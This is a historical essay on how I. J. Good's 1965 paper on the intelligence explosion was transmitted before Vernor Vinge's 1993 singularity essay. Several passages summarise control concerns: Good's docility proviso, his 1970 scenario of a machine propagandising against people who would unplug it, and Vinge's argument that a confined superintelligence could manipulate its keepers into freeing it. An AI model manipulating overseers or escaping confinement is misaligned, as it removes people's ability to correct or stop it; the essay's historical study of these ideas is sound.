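# How I. J. Good's 1965 Paper on Ultraintelligent Machines Stayed Known Before 1993

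## Good's 1965 paper and why its survival needs explaining

Irving John "Jack" Good (1916–2009) was a British statistician and wartime codebreaker. In 1965 he published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", a long paper on brains and computers. In one paragraph, he argues that a machine that outdoes people at all intellectual work would also outdo them at designing machines. It would therefore design a better machine, which would design a still better one, and this "intelligence explosion" would soon leave human intelligence far behind. Writers on the future of artificial intelligence now routinely quote that paragraph, but for decades researchers seldom cited the paper.

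Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction novelist, quoted Good's paper in his 1993 essay "The Coming Technological Singularity". He predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after, according to the abstract on organism.earth's *Irving John Good* page. He used "Technological Singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to humans.

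Good's paper appeared 28 years before Vinge's essay. In that time, some publication, person or group must have passed Good's argument on to later readers. Finding out what kept the argument known is a separate task from finding out how it reached Vinge.

### Good's career

Good took his doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge in 1941 and went to Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center. The Guardian's *Irving John "Jack" Good* dates his first shift there to May 27, 1941. His curriculum vitae, Virginia Tech's *Good, Irving John* (2004), describes him as the main statistician at Bletchley under Alan Turing, then the chess champion Hugh Alexander, then the mathematician Max Newman. It also credits him with more than half the theory for using Colossus, an early electronic computer used against German teleprinter ciphers.

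After the war he lectured on mathematics and electronic computing at Manchester, then spent eleven years at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and three at the Admiralty Research Laboratory. A few weeks of consulting for IBM in 1958 and 1959 mattered more for the 1965 paper than any of these posts, because IBM wanted his opinion of the Perceptron, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's early artificial neural network. He consulted for the Institute for Defense Analyses in the United States from 1962 to 1964, held a research fellowship at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory until 1967, and then moved permanently to Virginia Tech. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) gives 1994 as the year he became emeritus.

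Good's career gave readers in 1965 little reason to expect a major statement about artificial intelligence. His work on Colossus stayed secret until 1974, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*. Colleagues knew him mainly as an advocate of Bayesian statistics, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them as evidence comes in. The same biography credits him with more than 900 papers, so anyone who followed his work had much else to read.

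### From lectures to print

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) grew out of two talks. Good gave one in October 1962 at a conference on "biocommunications" at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the other in January 1963 at the winter meetings of the IEEE, the electrical engineers' professional body. Good writes that he completed the first draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964. The paper fills pages 31 to 88 of volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*, a series of long survey articles for specialists. The volume carries a 1965 copyright date, which Virginia Tech's 2005 reprint repeats, but some bibliographies list the paper under 1966, so anyone searching for early citations has to try both years.

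### The argument

Good opens with a claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. The famous paragraph comes two pages later, at the start of the paper's second section. Laid out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
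3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Step 3 is stronger than it may look. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and that machine is far better at design than they are, so it should be able to improve on their work, including itself. Step 4 is weaker. An explosion requires each new machine to find a further improvement, and the gains must not shrink or slow down so much that the process stops. Good says an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he gives no rate of improvement and no reason to think the gains would continue.

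The control proviso in step 5 is also odder than a general warning to be careful, because Good expects the machine itself to explain to people how to control it. That requires the machine to be cooperative already. James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, observes that people who quote the paragraph usually leave out both this proviso and the paper's opening sentence. This helps historians trace quotations, since one that includes the proviso cannot come solely from one that dropped it.

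Good answers two objections. The first comes from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. Good replies that such a machine could instead improve itself gradually, by acquiring new equipment, until nobody would recognize it. The second comes from B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence when it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agrees that a merely human-level machine would be uneconomical. But he thinks it "fairly probable", without offering a calculation, that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. He takes Bowden's remark as a sign that highly intelligent people can overlook the possibility of an intelligence explosion.

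He is more playful about the machine's value. The economist C. F. Carter had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. Good suggests that an ultraintelligent machine would be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, but adds that "the sign is uncertain" because the human race might become redundant.

In his conclusions, Good calls it "more probable than not" that someone will build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and expects it to transform society "in an unimaginable way". No one had built one by the end of the century. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat later found among Good's papers, Good suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival" in the paper's opening sentence.

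Good finds it curious that people so seldom make his point outside science fiction, and adds that "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." So he did not regard the idea as his alone. A novelist could have come across the idea of machines designing better machines without hearing of Good.

### What fills the other pages

The section with the famous paragraph takes up about four of the paper's 58 pages, and much of it concerns chess programs, the number of neurons in the cortex and the case for parallel hardware. About 38 pages, from 40 to 78, deal with meaning, recall and a theory of how the brain stores both. The longest section, on "cell assemblies and subassemblies", is twenty pages long.

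The theory modifies one by the psychologist Donald Hebb, who had proposed that a thought corresponds to a cell assembly, a large group of neurons spread through the cortex that fire together for roughly half a second. Good added subassemblies, smaller and more tightly connected groups that stay active for typically about ten seconds after the assembly has broken up. They help determine which assembly fires next. He used them to explain how the mathematician A. C. Aitken could recite hundreds of digits of pi. In the opening digits, the run 415926 is enough to fix the next digit as 5. If the traces of the last six digits are still active in the brain, they can together trigger the right next digit.

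Other pages treat memory as a library search, with mathematics to match. If a reader looks for a document *D* using index terms *W*₁ to *W*ₘ, Good writes

log P(*D* | *W*₁ … *W*ₘ) = log P(*D*) + I(*D* : *W*₁ … *W*ₘ).

The left side is the log of the probability that *D* is the document wanted, given the terms. It equals the log of the probability before the search plus the information the terms supply about *D*. Good then spends several pages on why this information is hard to estimate when the terms depend on one another.

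A psychologist or a librarian could learn a lot from this material without ever thinking about machines overtaking people, and so could anyone who relied on a summary. In an online abstract of *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine* (1966), two sentences give the definition and the step to better machines, and the other four cover the brain and the subassembly theory. The abstract omits both the intelligence explosion and the proviso about control. It illustrates how a fair summary of most of the paper can leave out its most famous idea, though it isn't evidence of what people read before 1993.

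This explanation for the paper's obscurity has limits. The title names the ultraintelligent machine, the argument appears on the third page, and the conclusions return to it. Readers who started at the beginning would have found the argument, so the people likely to miss it were those who were reading for something else or never opened a specialist volume on computing.

### Three earlier versions

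In the famous paragraph of his 1965 paper, Good cites three of his own earlier publications, so he was not presenting the intelligence explosion as a new idea. The three differ in how much of the argument they contain.

The oldest is Good's 1951 review of *Calculating Instruments and Machines* by the physicist D. R. Hartree, in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*. Good suggests that a machine would probably cross the threshold from a man's intellectual inferior to his intellectual superior if it "could do its own programming". Such a machine might become "a modern oracle", but Good does not describe a chain of ever better machines.

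The chain appears in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), the report that came out of his IBM consulting. After sixteen pages on neurons and Rosenblatt's Perceptron, Good turns on the last page of text to what happens once a machine is good enough to design a better one. He writes that an "explosion" will "clearly occur", that people will no longer need to work, and that the result will be either Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handle the problem. The important thing, he writes, is to give them the aim of serving human beings. He also worries that if no artificial brain is much use until it nears some critical size, the world could pass very quickly from having no good machines to having many exceedingly good ones. He therefore favors work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which he thinks would lengthen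 the transition and give people time to adapt.

The third publication, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), is a short chapter in *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology that Good edited. In it he imagines engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, and then, for a little more money, one with that of the baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. An "explosive development in science" would follow, which he guessed would happen in 1978. He is more cautious here than in 1965, when he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. He allows that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, although he thinks it "odds on" that there is none, and in a note he wonders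 whether a brain with too many neurons would have insuperable problems of organization.

None of the three uses the words "ultraintelligent", "intelligence explosion" or "last invention", so the wording helps distinguish the 1965 paper from its predecessors. A later writer who only describes machines designing better machines could have got the idea from the IBM report, the anthology or a science-fiction magazine, but one who reproduces the definition of an ultraintelligent machine, or the sentence about the last invention, most likely got it from the 1965 paper, something that quoted it, or a later piece in which Good repeated it.

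### Opportunity, match and testimony

Three kinds of evidence can connect a source with Vinge.

Opportunity is evidence that a later writer could have come across a source, such as the source's date, circulation and readership. For example, a science-fiction writer could easily have read Arthur C. Clarke's 1968 novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Clarke names Good in the novel, but the passage that the IEEE Computer Society quotes is about Good and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky finding a way to grow artificial brains, and it doesn't mention an intelligence explosion.

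"Match" means evidence that the source contains the wording or ideas that Vinge reproduces. A magazine article that printed Good's definition and the control proviso would match the 1965 paper closely. The 1962 chapter matches the paper's ideas but not its wording.

Testimony is a statement by Vinge, or by someone who knew him, about what he read or heard and when. An example would be an interview in which Vinge named the book where he first came across Good's argument. Testimony could settle questions that comparing texts cannot, although people often misremember where they first met an idea, especially decades later.

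It is tempting to reason that if a source described Good's argument and appeared before 1993, Vinge probably got it there. Good's own statistics show what is wrong with this. He measured how strongly a piece of evidence *E* supports a hypothesis *H* by its "weight of evidence":

log [ P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*) ].

Let *H* be the hypothesis that Vinge read a particular source before he wrote his essay, and *E* the fact that the source appeared before 1993. The search covers only sources from before 1993, because a later one could not have influenced the essay. For these sources, *E* has probability 1 whether or not Vinge read them, so the likelihood ratio is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the date gives no evidence about which of them he read.

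Even a word-for-word match doesn't always show which source a writer used. If five books print the same sentence from Good and it appears in Vinge's essay, he could have taken it from any of the five or from the original in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*. A reader can identify the source only if the essay repeats a peculiarity found in just one of them, such as a misprint, an unusual cut or an extra detail.

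## What Vinge's own writings show about his knowledge of Good

By March 1993 Vinge had four sentences of Good's 1965 paper, nearly word for word, and a full reference to the volume that contains them. Any account of the route from Good to Vinge has to explain how Vinge got those sentences. His expectation that machines would overtake people needs no link to Good, since he had published it ten years earlier and could have reached it through science fiction or his own thinking.

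### When Vinge said he found the paper

Vinge said in a 2007 interview that he "didn't find" Good's 1965 paper "until probably the 1990s". He made the remark in passing in Reason magazine's *Superhuman Imagination*, after the writer Mike Godwin asked him about the sources of his idea. Vinge began with the science fiction he had grown up on, by Olaf Stapledon, Poul Anderson and John W. Campbell Jr. He then listed people who had written about such things by the time he was a boy: the scientist J. D. Bernal, the engineer Vannevar Bush, and Good. He said Good's paper contains "almost exactly the notion of the Technological Singularity", though not the name.

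If "the 1990s" is right, Vinge found the paper between January 1990 and March 1993, since the 1993 essay sets the latest possible date. These dates fit what he told the science-fiction magazine *Locus* in a January 2001 interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity*. He recalled that NASA had asked him for a talk "in '92 or '93" and that in writing it he "tried to look at precursors". That search could easily have turned up Good's paper, but the only precursor he describes in the quoted passage is the mathematician John von Neumann, so the link to Good is an inference.

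The 2007 statement has some weaknesses as evidence. Vinge was recalling something from about fifteen years before, and he said "probably". In the same interview he dated Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* to 1990, although his own reference list gives 1988. A similar error about Good would move his discovery of Good's work back to the late 1980s, but hardly to the 1970s.

Vinge also spoke only of finding the paper, so he could have heard a summary of its argument years earlier without knowing where it came from. In the 1993 essay he recalls hearing about another of Good's ideas, the Meta-Golden Rule, in the 1960s, so he probably knew Good's name long before he found the paper.

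There is little sign that Vinge gave a late date for encountering Good's work to make his own look more original. A 2001 profile in The New York Times describes him as someone who "scrupulously assigns credit to others whenever he can" and who insisted that much of his work was derivative. In the interview where he gives the late date, he also gives Good more credit than he had in 1993.

### The 1983 column in *Omni*

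Vinge first used the term "singularity" in this sense on a conference panel in 1982. He first used it in print in January 1983, in an opinion column for the popular science magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction prints five sentences from it. Vinge predicts that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that human history will then reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the center of a black hole. He thinks this prospect already troubles science-fiction writers. In his view, they can't set an intelligible story more than a century ahead unless a nuclear war slows progress first.

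These five sentences do not name Good, use any of his terms, or include the central step of his argument, in which the machine designs a better machine. Vinge is interested in what people will be unable to understand afterwards. The sentences make up only about a tenth of the column, which Vinge remembered as 900 words long, so the rest might mention Good.

Later accounts can make Vinge's wording look closer to Good's than it is. In the sentence of his January 1983 *Omni* column that introduces the Singularity, Vinge wrote of "intelligences greater than our own". History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* says he used the name for the creation of the first "ultraintelligent machine", which suggests that he was using Good's vocabulary in the column. The entry also dates the column to January 1993, ten years too late.

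Suppose the whole column is silent about Good. Good's own measure, the weight of evidence, helps to show how little would follow. Let *K* be the hypothesis that Vinge knew Good's argument in 1983, and *S* the column's silence. If Vinge had never heard of Good, *S* was certain. If he had, the probability of *S* is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance that he would have named Good in a piece of this kind. The weight of evidence for *K* is therefore

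log [ P(*S* | *K*) / P(*S* | not *K*) ] = log (1 − *p*).

Someone who is initially 50% confident that Vinge knew the argument, and who sets *p* at 20%, should become only slightly less confident, at 44%. If they set *p* at 50%, their confidence should fall to 33%.

Vinge's later interviews suggest that *p* was low. In *Singular Visionary* (Kelly 1995), an interview for *Wired*, he explained that if people ever make machines as smart as humans, it is "only a small leap" to machines smarter than any human. He didn't mention Good, although he had quoted him at length less than two years before. In a 2008 interview, published after his death as *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban 2024), he again discussed the idea at length without mentioning Good. He talked about von Neumann and about an exchange with Moravec in 1982. So Vinge could know Good's paper well and still leave it out when speaking to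 a general audience. A 900-word magazine column with no notes is more like those interviews than like the 1993 essay, which has a long list of sources. His reputation for giving credit is only weak evidence for a higher *p*.

### Comparing the quotation with Good's text

Vinge wrote the essay for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held in Westlake, Ohio, on March 30 and 31, 1993. The organizers wanted speculative, long-range ideas, and they invited four keynote speakers who had each contributed to two fields. Vinge qualified as a mathematician and computer scientist who also wrote novels. His paper begins on page 11 of the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), and the quotation from Good is on page 13.

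In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge quotes Good to show that some people in the 1960s recognized what superhuman intelligence would imply. The paper treats Good as a forerunner but never calls him the source of Vinge's idea. Its reference to Good gives the title, volume, both editors, publisher, year (1965) and pages (31 to 88).

The quotation looks continuous apart from one ellipsis, but Vinge made more cuts than that:

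| Good's text, in order | What Vinge does with it |
|---|---|
| Definition of an ultraintelligent machine | Keeps it, but writes "any any man" |
| Better machines and the intelligence explosion | Keeps it |
| Reference numbers for three earlier publications | Drops them without marking the gap |
| The "last invention" and the control proviso | Keeps both |
| Two sentences about science fiction | Drops them, with an ellipsis |
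| More than forty pages, mostly on the brain, memory and meaning | Skips them, under the same ellipsis |
| Prediction of an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century | Keeps it as far as "need make" |
| The rest of that sentence, which gives the intelligence explosion as the reason | Drops it and ends on a period |

Vinge could easily have introduced the doubled word in "any any man" himself rather than copying it from a source. In the NASA proceedings, the first "any" ends one line and the second begins the next, and typists often repeat a word at a line break. An earlier book or article with the same doubled word would be strong evidence that Vinge had used it. If no such text exists, we learn almost nothing about his source, because the slip already has an ordinary explanation.

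Two of the omissions are odd because the missing words would have helped Vinge. One is Good's remark, immediately after the control proviso, that it is sometimes worth taking science fiction seriously. Vinge was a science-fiction writer, and right after discussing the quotation he argues that science-fiction writers may have been the first to feel the impact of the Singularity. The other is Good's statement in the conclusions, close to where Vinge stops quoting, that he expects the machine to transform society "in an unimaginable way". This is closer to Vinge's own theme than anything he quoted. He may have been saving space, or he may not have had those sentences in front of him.

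### The magazine version and the 2003 annotations

The copy on Vinge's university website matches the NASA printing, including the repeated word in "any any man". Another web copy, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, also matches it but has a slightly longer list of sources.

Vinge revised his text within months of the symposium, and the new version appeared in the Winter 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review*. Stewart Brand, who was guest-editing an issue of the magazine, had invited him to write about the Singularity. In his introduction to Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, Brand recalls that Vinge "revised the piece" and sent it to him.

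This version corrects the doubled "any", which any proofreader would have noticed without seeing Good's paper. The quotation still omits the science-fiction remark and cuts the last sentence short. The magazine revision also drops the two passages on the Meta-Golden Rule and a comparison between Good's machine and the engineer Eric Drexler's proposals for using superhuman machines safely. It keeps the quotation, Vinge's comment on it and the full reference.

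One later version adds a bracketed note, after the words "left far behind", that Good "cites three of his earlier papers". Good's paragraph gives only their reference numbers, so whoever wrote the note must have looked them up in his reference list or learned from someone who had. If the note dated from 1993, it would be good evidence that Vinge or his editor had the paper open that year.

The bracket seems to date from 2003, ten years after the essay. It is missing from the electronic text of the *Whole Earth Review* article and from the copy on Moravec's website, both headed *Technological Singularity*. It appears in a reprint under the same title in the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader* (Vinge 2013), which includes comments that Vinge added in 2003. In a note to the quotation, he writes that he "took a close look at this paper" while preparing those comments. Vinge more likely wrote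 the bracket than an editor did, because he had just been reading the paper. Either way, the bracket is not evidence of what he had read when he wrote the essay.

### Whether Vinge had the paper in 1993

Vinge's full reference to Good's 1965 paper is evidence that he saw the paper itself. He could have copied it from someone else's bibliography, but he tended to mention where he had got things. In the same list he marks some items as private communications, explains that a philosophy paper also exists in a reprint, and asks for help with a reference he cannot find. The entry for Good's paper has no such comment. The passages he chose also fit someone who read the opening pages of a long technical paper and then turned to the conclusions. In 2007 Vinge spoke of finding the paper, rather than a quotation from it.

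His 2003 note, however, suggests that he did not know all of Good's paper in 1993. He writes that the paper is "even more insightful than the quote shown here", as if he had discovered how much he had missed. He singles out Good's suggestion that people and machines might work in close partnership on the way to the ultraintelligent machine, and his proposal for chess teams of humans and computers. Vinge had argued for both ideas in 1993 without crediting Good. He devoted a large part of the essay to "Intelligence Amplification", his name for raising human intelligence through computers and networks, and he suggested letting human-computer teams into chess tournaments. Since he was so careful about credit, he probably did not know in 1993 that Good had proposed these ideas, although he may have read the pages and forgotten.

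Most of this evidence fits the explanation that Vinge saw the paper while preparing his talk, copied out two passages and did not study the rest until 2003. Working from notes would explain why he had an exact reference but did not use nearby sentences that suited him. A friend or an online correspondent could also have sent him the extracts. In the same list, he thanks "the net" for help in looking for the Meta-Golden Rule.

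The evidence does not rule out a secondary source, but that source would have to date from before March 1993 and quote Good's definition, the step to better machines, the control proviso and the prediction from the paper's conclusions. A book that quoted only the famous paragraph would not be enough unless Vinge had combined it with another source. A quotation that stopped at "the last invention that man need ever make", as the modern selection on organism.earth does, would also be insufficient because it would lack the proviso. Vinge could have first learned of the argument from a summary in someone else's words, but such a summary could not have given him the text he printed.

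### Vinge's judgement of Good

Vinge comments briefly on the quotation. He gives Good credit for seeing how the runaway would work, but complains that he "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". In Vinge's view, people could no more use an ultraintelligent machine as a tool than rabbits or chimpanzees can use people.

Vinge's argument against confinement is an objection to the control proviso, which requires a docile machine. He thinks confining an ultraintelligent machine is "intrinsically impractical". He asks readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do, so that a year for the prisoner passes in about half a minute for the masters. Vinge has little doubt that within a few years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom.

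He is no more hopeful about building rules into the machine's mind. He argues that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable than one without them, and that competition between people would favor the more dangerous design. Vinge thus gives reasons to expect that Good's condition for a good outcome will not be met.

The comment is fair to the quoted sentences but too harsh on Good's work. Good had raised the possibility of human redundancy in the 1965 paper and of extermination in his 1959 report for IBM. He does not develop either point at length, so Vinge could have read both texts and still said that Good failed to "pursue" them. But the comment is also what one would expect from a reader who knew the quotation better than the rest of the paper.

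Vinge's opinion of Good rose after he read the paper closely. In 1993 he praised Good with a reservation, in 2003 he called the paper more insightful than the extract, and in 2007 he found almost the whole idea of the Singularity in the paper.

### Later talks and histories

No other statement of when Vinge first read Good has been found. In notes for a talk in September 2005, Vinge (2005) lists Good's paper first under the possibility that AI research succeeds, ahead of a novel by the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén. He gives the full reference again and thanks Robert Bradbury for pointing him to a copy online, but does not say when he first read the paper. The 2008 interview does not include a date either. Vinge's date for finding the paper therefore depends on one aside from 2007, with some support from his recollection in 2001 of looking for precursors.

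Historians say more about who came first than about who influenced whom. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits the 1965 paper with originating the concept. Good published the argument long before Vinge's *Omni* column, which gives him a strong claim to priority but doesn't show that he influenced Vinge. If Vinge remembered correctly, he found the paper at least seven years after his column appeared, though readers who see Good's paragraph at the head of a history of the Singularity may assume that Vinge started from it.

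## Good's later papers on computers and society

Good admitted in the 1965 paper that his remarks about intelligent machines might sound fanciful, but in a passage that Barrat quotes, he said they seemed to him "very real and urgent, and worthy of emphasis outside of science fiction". He kept writing and talking about machine intelligence for nearly twenty years, in places ranging from a science weekly to the proceedings of an AI workshop. Most of these pieces were short, and some must have had far more readers than volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*, but very few people seem to have picked up the argument from them.

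Good numbered his publications. The main items that bear on computers and society, with the outlets and page ranges that Good (2003) gives in *I.J. Good's Shorter Publications List*, are these:

| Date | Piece | Outlet | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1965 | "Logic of man and machine" | *The New Scientist* | 2 |
| 1967 | "Human and machine logic" | *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* | 4 |
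| Spring 1970 | "Computers in the future: for better or worse" | *Context*, a Virginia Tech publication | 7 |
| 1970 | "Some future social repercussions of computers" | *International Journal of Environmental Studies* | 13 |
| 1971 | "Some future social implications of computers" | *Cybernetics, Simulation and Conflict Resolution*, a book | 29 |
| October 1971 | "Human and machine intelligence: comparisons and contrasts" | *Impact of Science on Society* | 18 |
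| January 1979 | Interview with Christopher Evans | *Omni* | 9 |
| 1982 | "Ethical machines" | *Machine Intelligence 10* | 6 |
| December 1983 | *Good Thinking* | University of Minnesota Press | 332 |

Good helped keep the 1965 paper findable by making a separate mimeographed index to it and offering reprints of most of his papers to anyone who asked. But his cross-references connect it to a conference paper on semantics and an essay on the subassembly theory of mind, and to none of the papers in the table. A reader who followed them from the 1965 paper would have been led to work on the brain.

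### *The New Scientist* and Gödel's theorem

Good's *New Scientist* article of April 15, 1965 dealt with an earlier step in the argument, whether a machine could be as intelligent as a person. According to Toon (2016), in *Can machines become more intelligent than man?*, Good was replying to the common view that it could not. He argued that human intelligence has limits and that people could eventually build a machine to match or exceed it. Toon takes the definition of an ultraintelligent machine and the intelligence explosion from the longer 1965 paper, so the two-page article probably did not contain them.

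The magazine also printed two letters from Good on the subject, and he then discussed it in a philosophy journal, where the dispute was about a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel. In *Human and Machine Logic* (2003), a reprint of the 1967 article, Good explains that for any consistent formal system that contains arithmetic, someone who understands Gödel's construction can write down a statement *G* that is true but that the system cannot prove. A program that represents the system will never print *G*, even if it applies the rules of inference in a random order. Some people concluded from this that human minds can do something no machine can.

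The trouble with that conclusion is that writing down *G* is itself mechanical. A programmer can add *G* to the system, and the machine will then print it, although the enlarged system will have its own unprovable statement. Good stated his view in the title of a 1969 sequel, "Gödel's theorem is a red herring".

If Gödel's theorem showed that no machine could equal a mathematician, the ultraintelligent machine Good defined would be impossible, so he had good reason to answer the objection. But philosophers could argue about it for years without asking what such a machine would design. The debate kept Good known as a defender of machine intelligence, but it probably did little to spread his idea of an intelligence explosion.

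### The 1970 paper

Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, came much closer to restating the whole argument. He used the history of computers and programs to predict what would come next, and sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of which were still in the future. He also referred readers to a "previously published argument" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades. This was most likely the 1965 paper, so readers could have found the original through the reference.

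Good expected the machine in about 1993 or 1994. Eight years earlier, in 1962, he had guessed that the burst of scientific progress set off by such a machine would come in 1978. His forecast had therefore slipped by about fifteen years, which is a bad sign for a forecast, though he could reasonably have said he was learning from slow progress. He also expected something like the internet sooner than it came.

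The paper covers control in more detail than the 1965 paper, where Good went no further than the control proviso. He took up the obvious suggestion that people could unplug a dangerous machine. He also imagined the machine spreading propaganda against people who wanted to be rid of it, whom he called "Ludditeniks", after the English workers who smashed textile machinery. Switching a machine off takes someone both able and willing to do it, so a machine that can persuade people doesn't need to block access to the switch.

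Good proposed that people start an association to deal with the dangers, since he wanted the implications and the safeguards thoroughly discussed before the machine arrived. He had suggested no such practical step in the famous paragraph of 1965, where he relied on the machine to explain how to control it. Elsewhere in the later paper he described a scheme for "press-button peace", based on international cooperation by computer, and many other uses for computers, some of them simple extensions of what already existed. Readers could easily have taken the ultraintelligent machine as one more prediction in a long list.

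Leslie Pendleton, who became Good's assistant in 1980, told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. The written evidence is a 1998 note in which he replaced "survival" with "extinction", but he had already emphasized the dangers as well as the promise in his 1970 paper.

Good published the material in three forms, none of them in an obvious place for an AI researcher to look. The longest was the chapter in *Cybernetics, Simulation and Conflict Resolution*, edited by Douglas Knight. The journal article was a revision less than half as long, published in the first issue of a new journal whose readers were presumably interested in environmental questions. The shortest version went to readers at Good's own university.

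### Did anyone cite it?

The 1970 paper became briefly famous because Good, in classifying generations of computers, mentioned a machine from his wartime codebreaking and so let slip details of work that was still secret. Historians of computing had good reason to notice this disclosure. The paper's discussion of the ultraintelligent machine and the association Good proposed drew almost no response.

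*Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a 2012 article by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, cites Good's 1970 paper for what it says about machine superintelligence. In an online discussion that year, one reader called it odd that the article would be the first to do so. If the reader was right, Good's second main treatment of the subject went 42 years without being cited for it.

A single earlier citation would refute this remark, and none has come to light, but one could have been missed because the three versions have different titles. A search for "repercussions" would miss citations of the book chapter, whose title has "implications" instead, and of the campus version, whose title has neither word. Journalists and popular writers also often use a paper without citing it. The remark itself was an aside in a conversation and was not based on a survey.

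The same discussion is better evidence that people had forgotten the paper. Its participants were closely interested in this subject, yet they treated the paper as a discovery, and one of them had to ask strangers for help getting a copy from behind a paywall. One participant compared Good's proposed association to the Singularity Institute. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with the same dangers, was apparently founded without any help from his proposal.

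A later researcher would normally have found the paper through citations, and it seems to have had none that would have helped. People could still have read it without leaving a record, as a novelist might have done in a university library in 1971.

### UNESCO's journal and *Omni*

Good's 1971 article on human and machine intelligence had a wider distribution, appearing in English and French in the UNESCO journal *Impact of Science on Society*. The next summer, *RUR: Journal of Cybernation and Public Affairs* reprinted it in an issue about human and machine intelligence, and Good's list also records plans for a reprint in a volume commemorating Turing. Readers interested in policy could have come across it in several countries. But its subtitle, "comparisons and contrasts", fits an article about how people and machines differ at least as well as one about machines designing better machines,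 so the number of printings is weak evidence of how far the idea of an intelligence explosion spread.

Christopher Evans, a British psychologist and computer scientist, recorded an interview with Good on cassette in 1973. His interview for *Omni*, listed in a bibliography of magazine contents as *I. J. Good* (Evans 1979), ran in the January 1979 issue and gave Good a much larger audience. *Omni* printed science fiction alongside popular science, and the issue cost two dollars at a newsstand, so this was the easiest of Good's later appearances for a science-fiction writer to find.

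Good was unhappy with the result, because the magazine had mistakenly left out the corrections to the transcript that he sent in April 1978. In April 1979 it printed his letter "Intelligence vs. information", which pointed out the errors, and in August it printed another, "Newts in Dark Caves". Regular readers of *Omni* therefore had three chances to notice his name that year.

Someone could have learned about the ultraintelligent machine from *Omni* and later forgotten that the idea was Good's. Something similar happened to the statistician Andrew Gelman with one of Good's phrases. In *I. J. Good corner* (2025), he recalls reading an *Omni* article about "partly-baked ideas" in his school library more than 45 years earlier. The winning entry was a scheme to make a Venus flytrap fly by speeding up its cycle of day and night until its leaves flapped. Gelman remembered the flytrap almost exactly,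 but he thought of the phrase as the magazine's. It comes from Good, who had used it in the subtitle of his 1962 anthology.

Good also appeared on British television in 1979, in the last part of Evans's six-part series *The Mighty Micro*. Afflictor's *I.J. Good* lists him among four guests who discussed the promise and problems of the future. Evans had died before the series was finished, and the producer and guests presented the final program. British viewers could have heard Good there, but this does less to explain how an American novelist learned of him.

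### AI researchers and statisticians

"Ethical machines" gave Good a chance to reach AI researchers. It appeared in the proceedings of the tenth Machine Intelligence workshop, part of a series that Donald Michie, who had also worked at Bletchley Park, helped to edit. The title suggests a concern with how machines ought to behave, which is close to the worry behind the control proviso. But the paper took up six pages near the end of a volume of more than 550, and researchers who followed the series would have had good reason to associate Good with chess and probability instead. He had written a "five-year plan for automatic chess" for the second volume, analyzed a game between two chess programs for the fourth, and returned to computer chess in the eighth. The magazine *Chess* even paraphrased the five-year plan.

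*Good Thinking*, a collection of Good's papers on the foundations of probability, is relevant here mainly because statisticians kept reading it for a long time. Good's list records that the book reprints "Rational decisions" and a paper on explanation, but it lists no reprint of the 1965 paper. The list isn't reliable on this, since its entry for a letter on "46656 varieties of Bayesians" also omits the book, although a reader's comment on Gelman's post says the letter is in it. Still, a 58-page paper on brains and machines would be an odd choice for a 332-page book about probability.

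Its readers discussed it as statistics. Another comment on the post quotes James Berger's 1985 review, which predicted that people would come to see Good as the founder of a pragmatic Bayesian philosophy and complained mildly about his frequent digressions. Dennis Lindley, who regretted having underestimated Good, wrote a 1990 overview of his work whose title covers probability, statistics and the philosophy of science. Gelman had long thought Good's career rather disappointing, and revised that view partly after looking at the 1965 paper, which he calls "pretty impressive". If a leading Bayesian could know Good's statistics for decades without giving that paper much weight, the statistical books were a poor way to spread its argument.

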